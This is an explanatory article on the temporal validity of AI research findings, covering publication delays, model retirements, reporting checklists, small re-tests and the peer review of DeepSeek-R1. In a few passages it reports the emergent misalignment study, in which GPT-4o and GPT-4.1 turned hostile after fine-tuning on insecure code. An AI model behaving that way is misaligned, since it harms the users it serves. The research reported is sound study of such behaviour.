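Journals could instead ask for a re-test only when the best available model is more than ten points ahead of the tested one in general ability. A team that started with the best model would then have almost nine months before the rule applied, and most papers would need at most one re-test. But a ten-point gain may matter far more for some tasks than for others.

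Iacono proposes a smaller commitment for conclusions that are important and likely to change. Authors would choose a few cases before seeing any new results, favouring difficult questions and serious failures, and run a newer model on only those cases. They would publish the outcome next to the original analysis, even if it was unfavourable. A test this small can reveal a large change but would miss a modest one. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 50 randomly chosen questions could easily fall between 57% and 83%.

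Iacono also suggests adding a short note at acceptance that lists the relevant models released since the tests and the conclusions they might affect. This takes less work because it requires no new experiment, and it would have suited the Turkish dental study. Zhou and colleagues did something similar in 2024 when they put their examples from newer models in a separate public document.

Editors can also ask authors to change the claim instead of the experiment. Betley and colleagues told the referee that their main contribution was showing that emergent misalignment exists. GPT-4o alone was enough to show that. They needed other models because they also claimed that the effect occurs across many models and is clearest in recent ones. If authors drop such claims, or name the models and test dates when they make them, a referee has much less reason to ask for another model.

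## Does a newer model overturn an older finding?

A newer model can quickly overturn a ranking or a claim that AI can't do something, but not a demonstration that an earlier model behaved in a certain way. Findings about what happens when people use AI are harder to judge, because they depend on the people as well as the model. In February 2026, one such finding, about medical advice from chatbots, led to a public argument about how old the tested models were.

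### What the Oxford study found

On 9 February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026), a randomised study led from the University of Oxford. It tested whether language models help ordinary people work out what might be wrong with them and what to do about it.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the best course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

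The team then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

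The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

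### Were the models too old?

Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, objected that the participants had used only those three models, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. By then, ChatGPT users had GPT-5.2 and Meta had released Llama 4.

Roose was right about the age of the models. GPT-4o, the newest of the three, was 637 days old when the study was published. But when the team began collecting data in August 2024, GPT-4o was 100 days old and among the strongest models available.

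The dates in the paper also show where the 637 days went, which the large audits couldn't do for most of their papers:

| Period | Length | Share of the model's age |
|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-4o to the end of data collection | 154 days | 24% |
| End of data collection to submission | 202 days | 32% |
| Submission to publication | 281 days | 44% |

If *Nature Medicine* had published the paper on the day it arrived, GPT-4o would still have been almost a year old. The journal's share of the delay includes the 110 days between acceptance and publication, after the referees had finished.

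The age of the models doesn't settle whether the conclusion is out of date. In their paper, Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but said it was unclear whether real users would benefit, because much of the failure came from how people and models communicated.

Their figures show how much was lost in the conversations.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
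| Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right action when given the whole scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. Participants included one in their final answer in at most 34.5% of cases, so they left out about half of the useful suggestions.

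If a newer model named a relevant condition every time it was given the whole scenario, but the same proportion of successes was still lost at later steps, the participants' success rate would rise from 34.5% to about 36%, still well below the control group's. Better medical knowledge alone would barely change this part of the result. It might matter more for the choice of action, where the models had more room to improve.

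A newer model could also be better at conversation, by asking about symptoms people forget to mention or suggesting fewer wrong conditions. The models in the study suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones. Roose's objection is strongest here because developers can work on both problems.

Comparing the three models provides a small test of whether a better model helps users. GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3 when it worked alone, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions in conversation more often than the other two, yet its users named the fewest in their final answers. But all three models were released within a few weeks of each other, so a much stronger model could still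 improve users' results.

Bean and colleagues also cite two studies of professionals with similar results. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In the other, doctors using a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than either group. These results make it less likely that the Oxford finding was limited to three chatbots, although they aren't evidence about the models of 2026.

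A re-test would need new human participants. The Oxford team tried replacing people with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard. The control group would need repeating too. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results, so repeating only the chatbot groups would mean comparing a 2026 chatbot with a 2024 search engine.

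Roose's objection also applies more strongly to some descriptions of the study than to others. In their discussion, Bean and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested were ready for direct patient care. Results from newer models can't refute that. But elsewhere in the paper they refer to "current generations of LLMs", and a press release from Nature Asia (2026) applies the conclusion to "current LLMs". On their project page, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". By February 2026, tests of three models from spring 2024 were weak evidence for a claim about current chatbots.

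### Was a four-month-old comparison already obsolete?

In June 2026, Vinay Prasad, a physician and frequent critic of medical research, called another *Nature Medicine* paper "already obsolete," noting that its latest tests dated from February. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad (2026) also said that academic medicine was too slow to study such products.

The paper compared general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two AI tools made for clinicians. In the December 2025 preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 1,000 items from two public benchmarks: MedQA, which has exam-style questions, and HealthBench, which has conversations about health. The journal version tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1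 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to JMIR, a publisher of digital-health journals.

The general models came out ahead both times, so the paper's main finding held up in something close to a re-test. The comparison isn't exact, because the team also replaced GPT-4.1, which had been the only grader of the HealthBench answers, with a panel of three newer models.

Peer review also led to a better test. According to the paper's *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench, the grader and one of the best-performing models. In response, the researchers collected 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, had asked an AI model during their normal work. Twelve doctors then scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them.

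| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

Prasad summed up the result as "Gemini was best 4 months ago". The next release could make that claim out of date, but the doctors' scores didn't establish it, because the differences among the top three systems weren't statistically significant. Those three did differ significantly from the other systems, and all 12 doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

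A better version of GPT or Claude would strengthen that second finding. An improved version of OpenEvidence or UpToDate could overturn it, so readers choosing between products need to know whether those tools have changed since February. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least, was not out of date, since Gringras and Salahshoor still list it among the leading models of May 2026, alongside newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

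The companies that make the clinical tools had other objections. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper, alleging "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws", JMIR reports. A few weeks later, a preprint based on real OpenEvidence queries found OpenEvidence ahead on every measure, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*. This is a vendor's account and deserves some caution, but if it is right, the choice of questions and graders may affect this ranking more than four months of new model releases.

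Another referee pointed out that a newer model is more likely to have seen a public benchmark's questions during training, so a higher score on a re-test may partly reflect memorization. The 100 hospital questions avoided this problem because they had never been public.

### What would overturn each kind of claim?

The political scientist Kevin Munger uses the term "temporal validity" for how well a finding from one time applies at another. He developed the idea in research on social media, where a platform may change before a study of it is published. A study can be right about the period it covers and still have low temporal validity if its subject changes quickly.

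Iacono proposes sorting claims by how sensitive they are to new models. He expects high sensitivity in scores, rankings, statements about what AI can or cannot do, and product behaviour, such as which requests a chatbot refuses. In his scheme, error patterns and mechanisms vary more in sensitivity, and effects on people and institutions often change more slowly. He hasn't tested whether this sorting predicts which findings change.

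It is more useful to sort claims by what would overturn them, because his first group mixes claims that later models affect differently. A single success refutes "AI cannot do this", but no later model can refute "an AI model has done this".

| Claim | What would overturn it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A current score or ranking | A newer model that scores differently | Gemini gives better medical answers than GPT |
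| "AI cannot do X" | One model that does X | Language models fail the medical licensing exam |
| A behaviour can occur | Only a fault in the original experiment | GPT-4o turned hostile after training on insecure code |
| A trend across generations | New generations that break the pattern | Larger models avoid fewer questions |
| A mechanism | Evidence of a different cause, or models to which it doesn't apply | Rare things disappear when models train only on their own output |
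| An effect on people | A different result with new participants and a newer model | Chatbot users do no better than people without one |

Scores can change a lot from one release to the next. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 less than three months apart, and reported that GPT-5.6 scored 11 points higher on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. Iacono warns that such company figures may also reflect changes in prompts and tools.

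A claim that a model cannot do a task may be wrong even for the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the evaluation group Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail a task at first, then succeed when testers give them tools or a better set-up. So a failure in a simple test shows only that the model failed under those conditions. Testers need to make a serious effort to get the model to succeed before concluding that it cannot do the task.

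A finding that AI models can behave a certain way remains true after newer models are released, but it may matter less in practice. Axios describes a study led by a researcher at Brown University, which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The models tested included GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. If those models breached the standards in the study's tests, newer models don't change that result, but a patient today wants to know whether current models do the same.

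A finding may also go out of date because it led developers to fix the problem it described. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems".

A finding about a mechanism can stay true after newer models replace the ones researchers studied. For example, the proof that rare things disappear when each model trains only on its predecessor's output doesn't depend on any particular release. But it applies to a new model only if the developer trains it in roughly that way, and a new release can make that kind of training less likely.

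Findings about AI's effects on people are the hardest to judge. Human habits may change slowly, but these studies also test the model. If participants seeking medical advice failed because they left out symptoms, the next release might change the result by asking better questions. A more knowledgeable model might make little difference, though, if they failed because they distrusted correct advice.

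### What happened when researchers tested newer models?

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*, Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) gave models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. As earlier models became larger and more fluent, they increasingly gave that answer, much as people do. The trend stopped abruptly with ChatGPT, which mostly avoided the mistake.

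A paper that tested models only up to GPT-3 could have correctly reported that the bias increased with size in those models. A prediction that the next generation would be even more biased would have been wrong. The sorting works well here, since each new generation can refute a claim about a trend.

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of re-tests, covering three successive versions of each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). All 12 models answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, fairness and safety, with three different prompts.

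Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down, from one version to the next. Fan and colleagues estimate that chance alone would have produced a difference of about 2.2 points. An old score was therefore a poor predictor of the next version's score, even within the same model family.

The newer versions weren't reliably better. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons between neighbouring versions. All five scores fell between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, including accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, which dropped from 65.0% to 43.0%. Gemma's accuracy on the same test rose from 30.3% to 65.0% between its second and third versions. Rankings were also unstable, and a different model line took first place in nine of ten comparisons.

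These results are good evidence against assuming that an older model's score applies to a new one, but the size of the changes is less certain. Fan and colleagues used modified versions of four of the five benchmarks and tested only fairly small, compressed models. One step in the Yi series was to a larger model from the same month rather than a newer one.

The set-up may also have penalised wordier models. The team limited each answer to 64 tokens (words or parts of words), although one of the three prompts encouraged the model to reason before answering. A model that reasoned at length could have hit the limit before giving its answer, so some of the apparent declines may not reflect worse judgement.

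The broader conclusion that small open models often fail these tests held across all three versions, even though most individual scores changed considerably. No model averaged above 78% on any of the five benchmarks.

Betley and colleagues' finding that training on insecure code can cause wider misbehaviour also held in a newer model. But the rate of misbehaviour more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, so an estimate based on GPT-4o would have greatly understated the newer model's risk.

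These three cases fit the sorting reasonably well, but they don't validate it, because they are too few and weren't chosen at random. A proper test would classify many claims before re-testing them, then check whether the supposedly fragile ones failed more often.

### How many papers make claims that a newer model could overturn?

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit make class-level claims, meaning claims about AI in general (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). They used a DeepSeek model to sort the abstracts, then corrected its results with a hand-coded sample of 231, in which the share was 53.2%.

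Such claims are also becoming more common. The odds that an abstract makes one rise by about 23% a year. If 50% of abstracts made such a claim one year, about 55% would the next.

Gringras and Salahshoor didn't re-run any of the original evaluations, so their audit can't show how many conclusions would change with newer models. It doesn't imply that half of the abstracts are wrong, because some of the abstracts' general claims will also be true of newer models. A claim that AI in general can do something may even become better supported over time.

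The auditors tested a common suspicion about sceptical papers, that researchers conclude AI performs badly because they tested weak models. If so, papers with negative conclusions should have larger frontier gaps than papers with positive ones. The auditors compared the two groups in a sample of 12,660 papers, allowing for differences between fields, years and journals.

The analysis found no reliable difference between negative and positive papers in how close their models were to the best available model. The models in negative papers were an estimated 0.29 index points closer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. At the average rate of progress over the period, that interval runs from about three weeks closer to one week further behind. A simpler version of the analysis found a significant difference, but in the opposite direction from the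 one predicted.

The result relies on assumed test dates for most papers, but it does not support the idea that sceptical researchers choose weaker models. Optimistic papers have much the same problem, so readers should be just as careful about applying their scores to other models.

Two papers with the same frontier gap can have very different chances of being overturned. If a paper reports that language models fail at a medical task, a better model may succeed and overturn the finding. If a paper reports that they succeed, the next model will usually succeed too, although the Qwen results show that this isn't guaranteed.

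## How can a finding be checked and updated after its model is replaced?

Outsiders will soon lose access to two of the four models in the Turkish dental study by Güçlü and colleagues, which *Scientific Reports* published in July 2026. Google plans to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro on 20 October and OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5 on 11 December, according to dates collected in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026). After that, nobody outside the two companies will be able to repeat those parts of the test. Readers can still check the study's calculations if Güçlü and colleagues saved the models' answers, and anyone can put the same questions to newer models.

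Researchers have proposed several remedies, most of them inexpensive. Some have been used for years, but there is no good evidence yet that any of them keeps published conclusions up to date.

### How does a closed model become impossible to check?

A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release. Outsiders can only send it requests, either in an app or through an API, which lets other software use the model. OpenAI lists each model in its API as active, deprecated or shut down. A deprecated model still works, but OpenAI has announced its retirement. A model that has been shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API.

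Researchers can lose access to the model they studied even if they recorded the exact snapshot. In June 2026 OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would remove six dated snapshots, including GPT-5 of 7 August 2025 and o3 of 16 April 2025, according to *The change, and the date that matters*, a post on a software vendor's blog. A separate OpenAI email, copied in the developer-forum post *Deprecation notice*, set 23 July 2026 as the end date for several specialised snapshots, such as a version of GPT-4o for web search. Newer models can be removed too. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI gave notice on its *Deprecations* page for the chat versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, when GPT-5.2 was only about five months old.

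Some papers appear after the model has gone. Wolfrath and colleagues searched biomedical abstracts up to March 2026 for the names of specific models, with these results for some of the most common:

| Model | Retirement date | Papers naming it | Published after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 September 2025 | 101 | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | 172 | 57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 January 2026 | 70 | 9 |
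| GPT-3.5 Turbo | due 23 October 2026 | 1,256 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | due 23 October 2026 | 2,466 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | due 11 December 2026 | 170 | 0 |

In 2022, Liévin and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex narrowly passed a test of medical licensing questions. OpenAI withdrew Codex from general use in 2023, before *Patterns* published the paper in March 2024, so most readers could never repeat the test. Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich ran a study using text-davinci-003, which OpenAI also later withdrew. They could still inspect their data and code but could no longer resubmit their prompts.

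Wolfrath and colleagues counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 models that biomedical abstracts named most often, in 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the developer had retired the model by the time the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Only 2.9% of the mentions involved a model that was already retired.

The 42% depends heavily on OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October 2026, because those two models account for about three-fifths of those mentions. If OpenAI postponed the retirements by a year, the figure would fall considerably. But the count also leaves out papers that name only "ChatGPT", which are even harder to check.

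The two-year limit makes no difference for GPT-5, because the model will have been available for only 491 days. If a team had tested it and submitted a paper to *Science* on the day of its release, and publication had taken the typical 246 days, readers would have had about eight months left to repeat the test.

Different services can retire the same model on different dates. Microsoft's Azure, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models but sets its own retirement dates, so a snapshot may remain available there for a while after OpenAI has shut it down.

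### What if the model changes but the name doesn't?

A developer can also change which model an existing name refers to. OpenAI's API accepts undated names such as "gpt-5-mini" as well as dated ones such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07". In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether the undated name would keep working after the dated snapshot was removed, and which model it would then refer to. A researcher who had recorded only the undated name would need the answer to know which model a repeat of the experiment was testing.

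When a model is removed, researchers get an error message. A silent change is much harder to notice, because language models often give different answers to the same request anyway. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) repeatedly asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in a piece of text. On average, between 39% and 96% of the items that appeared in at least one of two runs appeared in both, depending on the model. If a model with 39% agreement gives a different list next month, that is little evidence that the model has changed. A researcher would need many runs from before and after to distinguish a change from the model's usual variation.

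### Do open weights solve the problem?

They solve most of it for people who have a copy of the weights and a computer that can run them.

But many researchers use open models through a hosting service, which can withdraw them. Sarkar tested eight open models on one commercial service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. The service withdrew four of them on 15 July. By 17 August, ten of the 15 models Sarkar had tested or tried to test were no longer available.

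Anyone can still run the published weights of a withdrawn model such as Google's Gemma 3, so Sarkar goes too far in concluding that nobody can re-examine the withdrawn models. But the result might not match the original, because Sarkar could not verify exactly which weights the service was running. The largest model in the study, from the French company Mistral, is also far too big for an ordinary computer's memory, because its 675 billion weights take up 1,350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

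A developer that promises to preserve a closed model's weights could bring the model back later, but outsiders can check a finding only if they're allowed to run the model. For research, a promise of continued access, particularly to the original snapshot and settings, would be much more useful than a promise of storage.

Saving a model's answers is the easiest way to keep a finding checkable after the model is replaced. Sarkar published 293 raw outputs, so anyone can still repeat several of the analyses without the models. In one analysis, about one in five of the rules and conditions that a model presented as copied from the text did not match anything marked in it.

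An earlier version of the study had reported that models from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Zhipu, were inaccessible. Sarkar now suspects that the study's software was at fault, because it timed out after 60 seconds and a model that reasons at length can take longer than that to answer. By then the service had retired the models, and the saved outputs weren't enough to establish the cause, so Sarkar withdrew the claim.

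### How often do authors identify what they tested?

Estimates range from fewer than one in five papers to nearly all of them, depending on who counts and how. Two audits add to the three of model age. In *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, de Wynter (2024) examined more than 2,000 papers from 2020 to 2024. Ko and colleagues checked 159 medical papers from leading journals, and Gringras and Salahshoor report the results of that check.

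| Audit | What the authors had to give | Where the auditors looked | Share that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iacono | A dated snapshot or something equally precise | Whole paper | 7 of 40 |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | The date of the tests | Full text | 18.4% of 4,757 |
| Ko and colleagues | The date of the tests | Medical papers in leading journals | 50.9% of 159 |
| Ko and colleagues | The model version | Medical papers in leading journals | 96.9% of 159 |
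| Bin Tareaf and colleagues, randomised trials | A version, access date, setting or similar detail | Title and abstract | 50.0% of 58 |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues, comparisons of models | A version, access date, setting or similar detail | Title and abstract | 83.4% of 574 |
| de Wynter | The model version or API | Full text of papers claiming record results | 73% |

Much of the spread comes from the auditors' different standards. "GPT-4o" is a version in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't meet Iacono's standard because OpenAI released several snapshots under that name. Bin Tareaf and colleagues were far more lenient, accepting any one of several details.

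Abstracts alone can't support Bin Tareaf and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can attribute half of the randomised evidence to a definite model version. A paper that compares GPT-4 with GPT-4o has to name both in its abstract, or readers couldn't follow the result. But the abstract of a randomised trial has to cover the participants, the treatment and the outcome in a few hundred words, so the authors may write "an AI chatbot" there and give the model snapshot in the methods section. Checking the conclusion would require reading the full text of the 29 trials whose abstracts gave no definite version, which might take a couple of days.

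The two figures for test dates are easier to compare because both audits looked for the same thing. Ko and colleagues studied only leading medical journals, while Gringras and Salahshoor included journals of all kinds and several other fields. They also told their software to ignore submission dates, publication dates and other substitutes for the test date. The difference between 50.9% and 18.4% may mean that leading medical journals ask for more detail, but it doesn't show that their rules caused the difference.

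Reporting seems to be improving. In the medical records that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined, the share that included a version or similar detail rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026. Some of that rise may have taken no effort from authors, because developers now sell more models under distinct names.

### Can checklists make authors report the model?

Reporting checklists specify which details authors should include. TRIPOD-LLM, for medical studies that use language models, has 19 main items and 50 sub-items. CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. MI-CLEAR-LLM, which Ko and colleagues used, includes the model version, the test date, the exact prompts and whether the model could search the web.

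Gringras and Salahshoor have proposed VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for simple tests of existing models. Its three core items are the exact model version, whether the claim fits the kind of model tested, and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. They estimate that most authors could cover these three in about two sentences.

The three core items don't include the test date, which is odd because missing dates caused so much trouble in the paper's own audit. Authors could add the date in a few words.

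Researchers disagree about whether a new checklist is needed. Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and others already require authors to identify the model, and that journals would only have to enforce this at submission. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that the existing guidelines were written for other kinds of study, such as clinical trials and prediction models, and that none fully covers the snapshot, date and settings in a simple test of a chatbot. Both could be right, and a journal could add a compulsory box for the snapshot and test date to its submission form before the disagreement is settled.

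Checklists are the most widely tried remedy, but the evidence that they work is mixed. De Wynter found that limitations sections were about as common in 2024 as in 2023, while ethics statements, statistical tests and shared code became less common. De Wynter credits conference rules that require limitations sections, but the study only compares trends, so other causes are possible. De Wynter also cites research in which rules meant to encourage reproducibility made no significant difference to how often authors shared code and data.

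Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. They acknowledge that the second audit could show whether reporting had changed, but not whether VERSIO-AI had caused the change. Even with perfect reporting, a model could still become unavailable, and readers still wouldn't know how its successor performs.

### What would a note at acceptance tell readers?

Iacono wants authors to add a note when their paper is accepted. For the Turkish dental study, it might have read: "Since we ran our tests, OpenAI has released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6. Our scores apply only to the models we tested, and the ranking may have changed."

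The note could also give any announced shutdown dates. OpenAI had announced the end of GPT-5 a month before *Scientific Reports* accepted the paper, so the authors could have told readers they had until 11 December to repeat that part of the study.

Writing such a note might take an hour or two, since developers publish their models' release and retirement dates. The main risk is that authors copy a standard sentence from paper to paper without thinking about which of their conclusions might change. Without new tests, a note also can't show whether a finding still holds. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues, for example, acknowledged that the models in their study of AI-detection tools were out of date and named newer ones for future work, but readers still don't know whether the tools can detect text from the newer models.

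Iacono added such a note to his own paper. He finished collecting data on 17 July 2026, and ten days later he listed two new Google models and explained why they didn't affect his results. This shows that an author can write a note quickly. He hasn't tested whether readers interpret findings more carefully when they have one.

### What could a re-test of 100 questions detect?

Unlike a note, a small re-test produces evidence about a newer model. The amount of evidence depends on the sample size.

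Suppose the original model got 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the team tests its successor on a random 100 of them. If the successor is equally good, its score will still vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The score will fall between 61% and 79% about 95% of the time, so the team can't treat a score in that range as evidence of a real change.

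The successor would need to be about 12 points better or 13 points worse than the original to have an 80% chance of scoring outside the range. Most models don't change that much between versions. In the re-tests by Fan and colleagues, scores moved by an average of eight points. A sample of 100 questions would detect a change of that size less than half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require between 200 and 250 questions.

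If the team saved the original model's answer to every question, it can compare the two models on the same 100 questions. This helps if the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. If their outcomes differ on only one question in ten, the team could detect a net change of about nine points. If they differ on one in five, the comparison is hardly better than it would be without the saved answers.

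A small sample is worth using when a person has to mark the answers. If a doctor spends five minutes reading each answer, 1,000 answers take about 83 hours and 100 take a little over eight. If a computer can mark them, the team may as well run all 1,000.

Iacono suggests choosing difficult questions and serious failures instead of a random sample. This makes good use of a small number of cases, but the score is easy to misread. Suppose the original model got 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, the team picks 100 of those, and the successor gets 40 right. The successor may not be better overall, because it may have started to fail on some of the 700 questions that the original got right. Some of the 40 may also be luck, since the original might have answered a few of them correctly on a second attempt. The team could check this by running the original again before the developer withdraws it.

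Selected cases work better for checking whether a dangerous failure still happens. One repeat is enough to show that it does, but showing that the failure has gone is harder. A model that gives dangerous advice in 3% of cases still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 random cases without a failure.

Small samples are a poor basis for new rankings. Sarkar ranked eight models on at most 22 texts each, then recalculated the ranking thousands of times on random redraws of those texts. The last-place model kept its position in 99% of the redraws, but the top two each kept theirs in only 68%.

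Iacono doesn't propose a fixed number of cases, and he leaves it to future research to determine whether small re-tests predict the results of full ones. A few authors have re-tested newer models before publication, but those re-tests don't show how small a re-test can be before its results become misleading.

### Who updates a paper after publication?

Preprint servers let authors post new versions and keep the old ones, so readers can see what changed. Gringras and Salahshoor used this feature to correct their estimates in September 2026. Iacono recommends posting re-tests the same way, with each result in a dated supplement that leaves the original analysis unchanged.

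It is difficult to get anyone to re-test a finding. Skjervold and colleagues published a study of an AI tool for diabetes in November 2025, when the GPT-4o snapshot it used was 479 days old. They presented their results as a record of one point in time and proposed future updates, but Iacono found no completed re-test. Authors move on to other projects, and a grant that paid for the first experiment may not pay for a second.

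An update also needs to report the same details as the original paper. The study that compared GPT-4 with human examiners, the oldest by model age in Iacono's audit, included a later check for changes in the model's behaviour. Iacono couldn't tell which model the check used or when it was done, so it is little help to someone deciding whether to use a current model for marking.

Automatic updates are realistic for some kinds of research. Bin Tareaf and colleagues published the code for their audit, so anyone can download the latest PubMed records and rerun the audit. Gringras and Salahshoor built a website, FrontierLag, where readers can enter a paper's identifier and see how far its model was behind the best one. The site can't show whether the paper's conclusion still holds, because nobody has repeated the experiment.

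### Could a trial replace its model halfway through?

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model. They could choose the newest model when they register the trial and switch later, or study a service, such as AI advice for patients, in which the model is only one part.

In a trial like the Oxford study of medical advice, the researchers could write a rule in advance for when to switch to a new model and which safety tests that model must pass first. They would have to keep the control group throughout the trial, because people's other sources of advice also change.

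Switching models during a study makes its estimates less precise. If the team switches halfway through, each model has only half of the participants, so the margin of error for its effect is about 1.4 times as large as with a single model. The margin for the difference between the two models' effects is twice as large. The Oxford team had 600 responses in each group and would have needed 1,200 in each to measure the effects of two successive models as precisely as it measured one. An ethics committee might also want to review each new model, which could use up much of the time the design was meant to save.

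Bin Tareaf and colleagues give no example of a trial that has done this. It would be cheaper to run the trial with one model and publish everything another team needs to repeat it, including the scenarios, recruitment plan and scoring rules. The second team would still have to recruit new participants, but it wouldn't have to design the study again.

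## Do general-science journals suit fast-moving evidence on AI safety?

General-science journals suit research on why models misbehave and how AI affects its users, because such findings usually stay useful for longer than review takes. They are a poor first outlet for evidence that a current model can do something dangerous, because companies and governments will often have made their decisions before the paper comes out. Authors can avoid much of the delay by posting a preprint before peer review.

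### What can referees get out of a company?

AI companies test their own models and largely decide how much to tell the public. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios in February 2026 that the only checks on AI development are "internal to the firms themselves". She argued that this is why the world needs peer-reviewed studies, since the companies have far more power than people who want to study them, regulate them or seek redress from them.

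Government institutes also test some models, and academics such as the Oxford team study them after release, so "only" is too strong. But outsiders can test a closed model only on its developer's terms.

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest example of what a journal can add to a company's own account. DeepSeek released the reasoning model in January 2025 along with a preprint, and *Nature* published a reviewed version of the paper on 17 September 2025. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a *Nature* news story.

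In response to the referees, the DeepSeek team described R1 in less human terms and explained more of the technical work, including the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety. In January, researchers at OpenAI had reportedly suspected that DeepSeek trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, which would have saved money and effort. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from the web, including any AI-written text already there.

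*Nature* published the referees' reports and the authors' replies with the paper, as China Daily noted, so DeepSeek's denial is now on the record. Lewis Tunstall, a referee and an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure the denial was true, but he found it plausible because other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested that DeepSeek's method didn't need OpenAI's data. Those laboratories could start once the preprint was out, so some of the best evidence for the denial came from outside the review.

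The supplementary material also disclosed that R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek had not published the $294,000 figure before, but may have added it without a referee asking, so this is weaker evidence of what review can achieve.

Review and production together took at most about eight months, assuming the team posted the preprint before submitting the paper. That is slightly less than the nine months *Nature* took to publish the study of emergent misalignment. DeepSeek had already released an updated R1 in May.

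DeepSeek did not publish its training data even after its R1 paper went through peer review. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay by a researcher in AI governance, complains that the main text covers the data in one sentence, which gives the internet as the only source. The 83 pages of supplementary material give the number of mathematics problems and the amount of code the team used, but not where they came from or whether they raise copyright problems. The essay also calls the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objects that the tests were static, whereas malicious users keep looking for new ways to attack a model. It adds that the paper doesn't discuss who is responsible if R1 produces something harmful.

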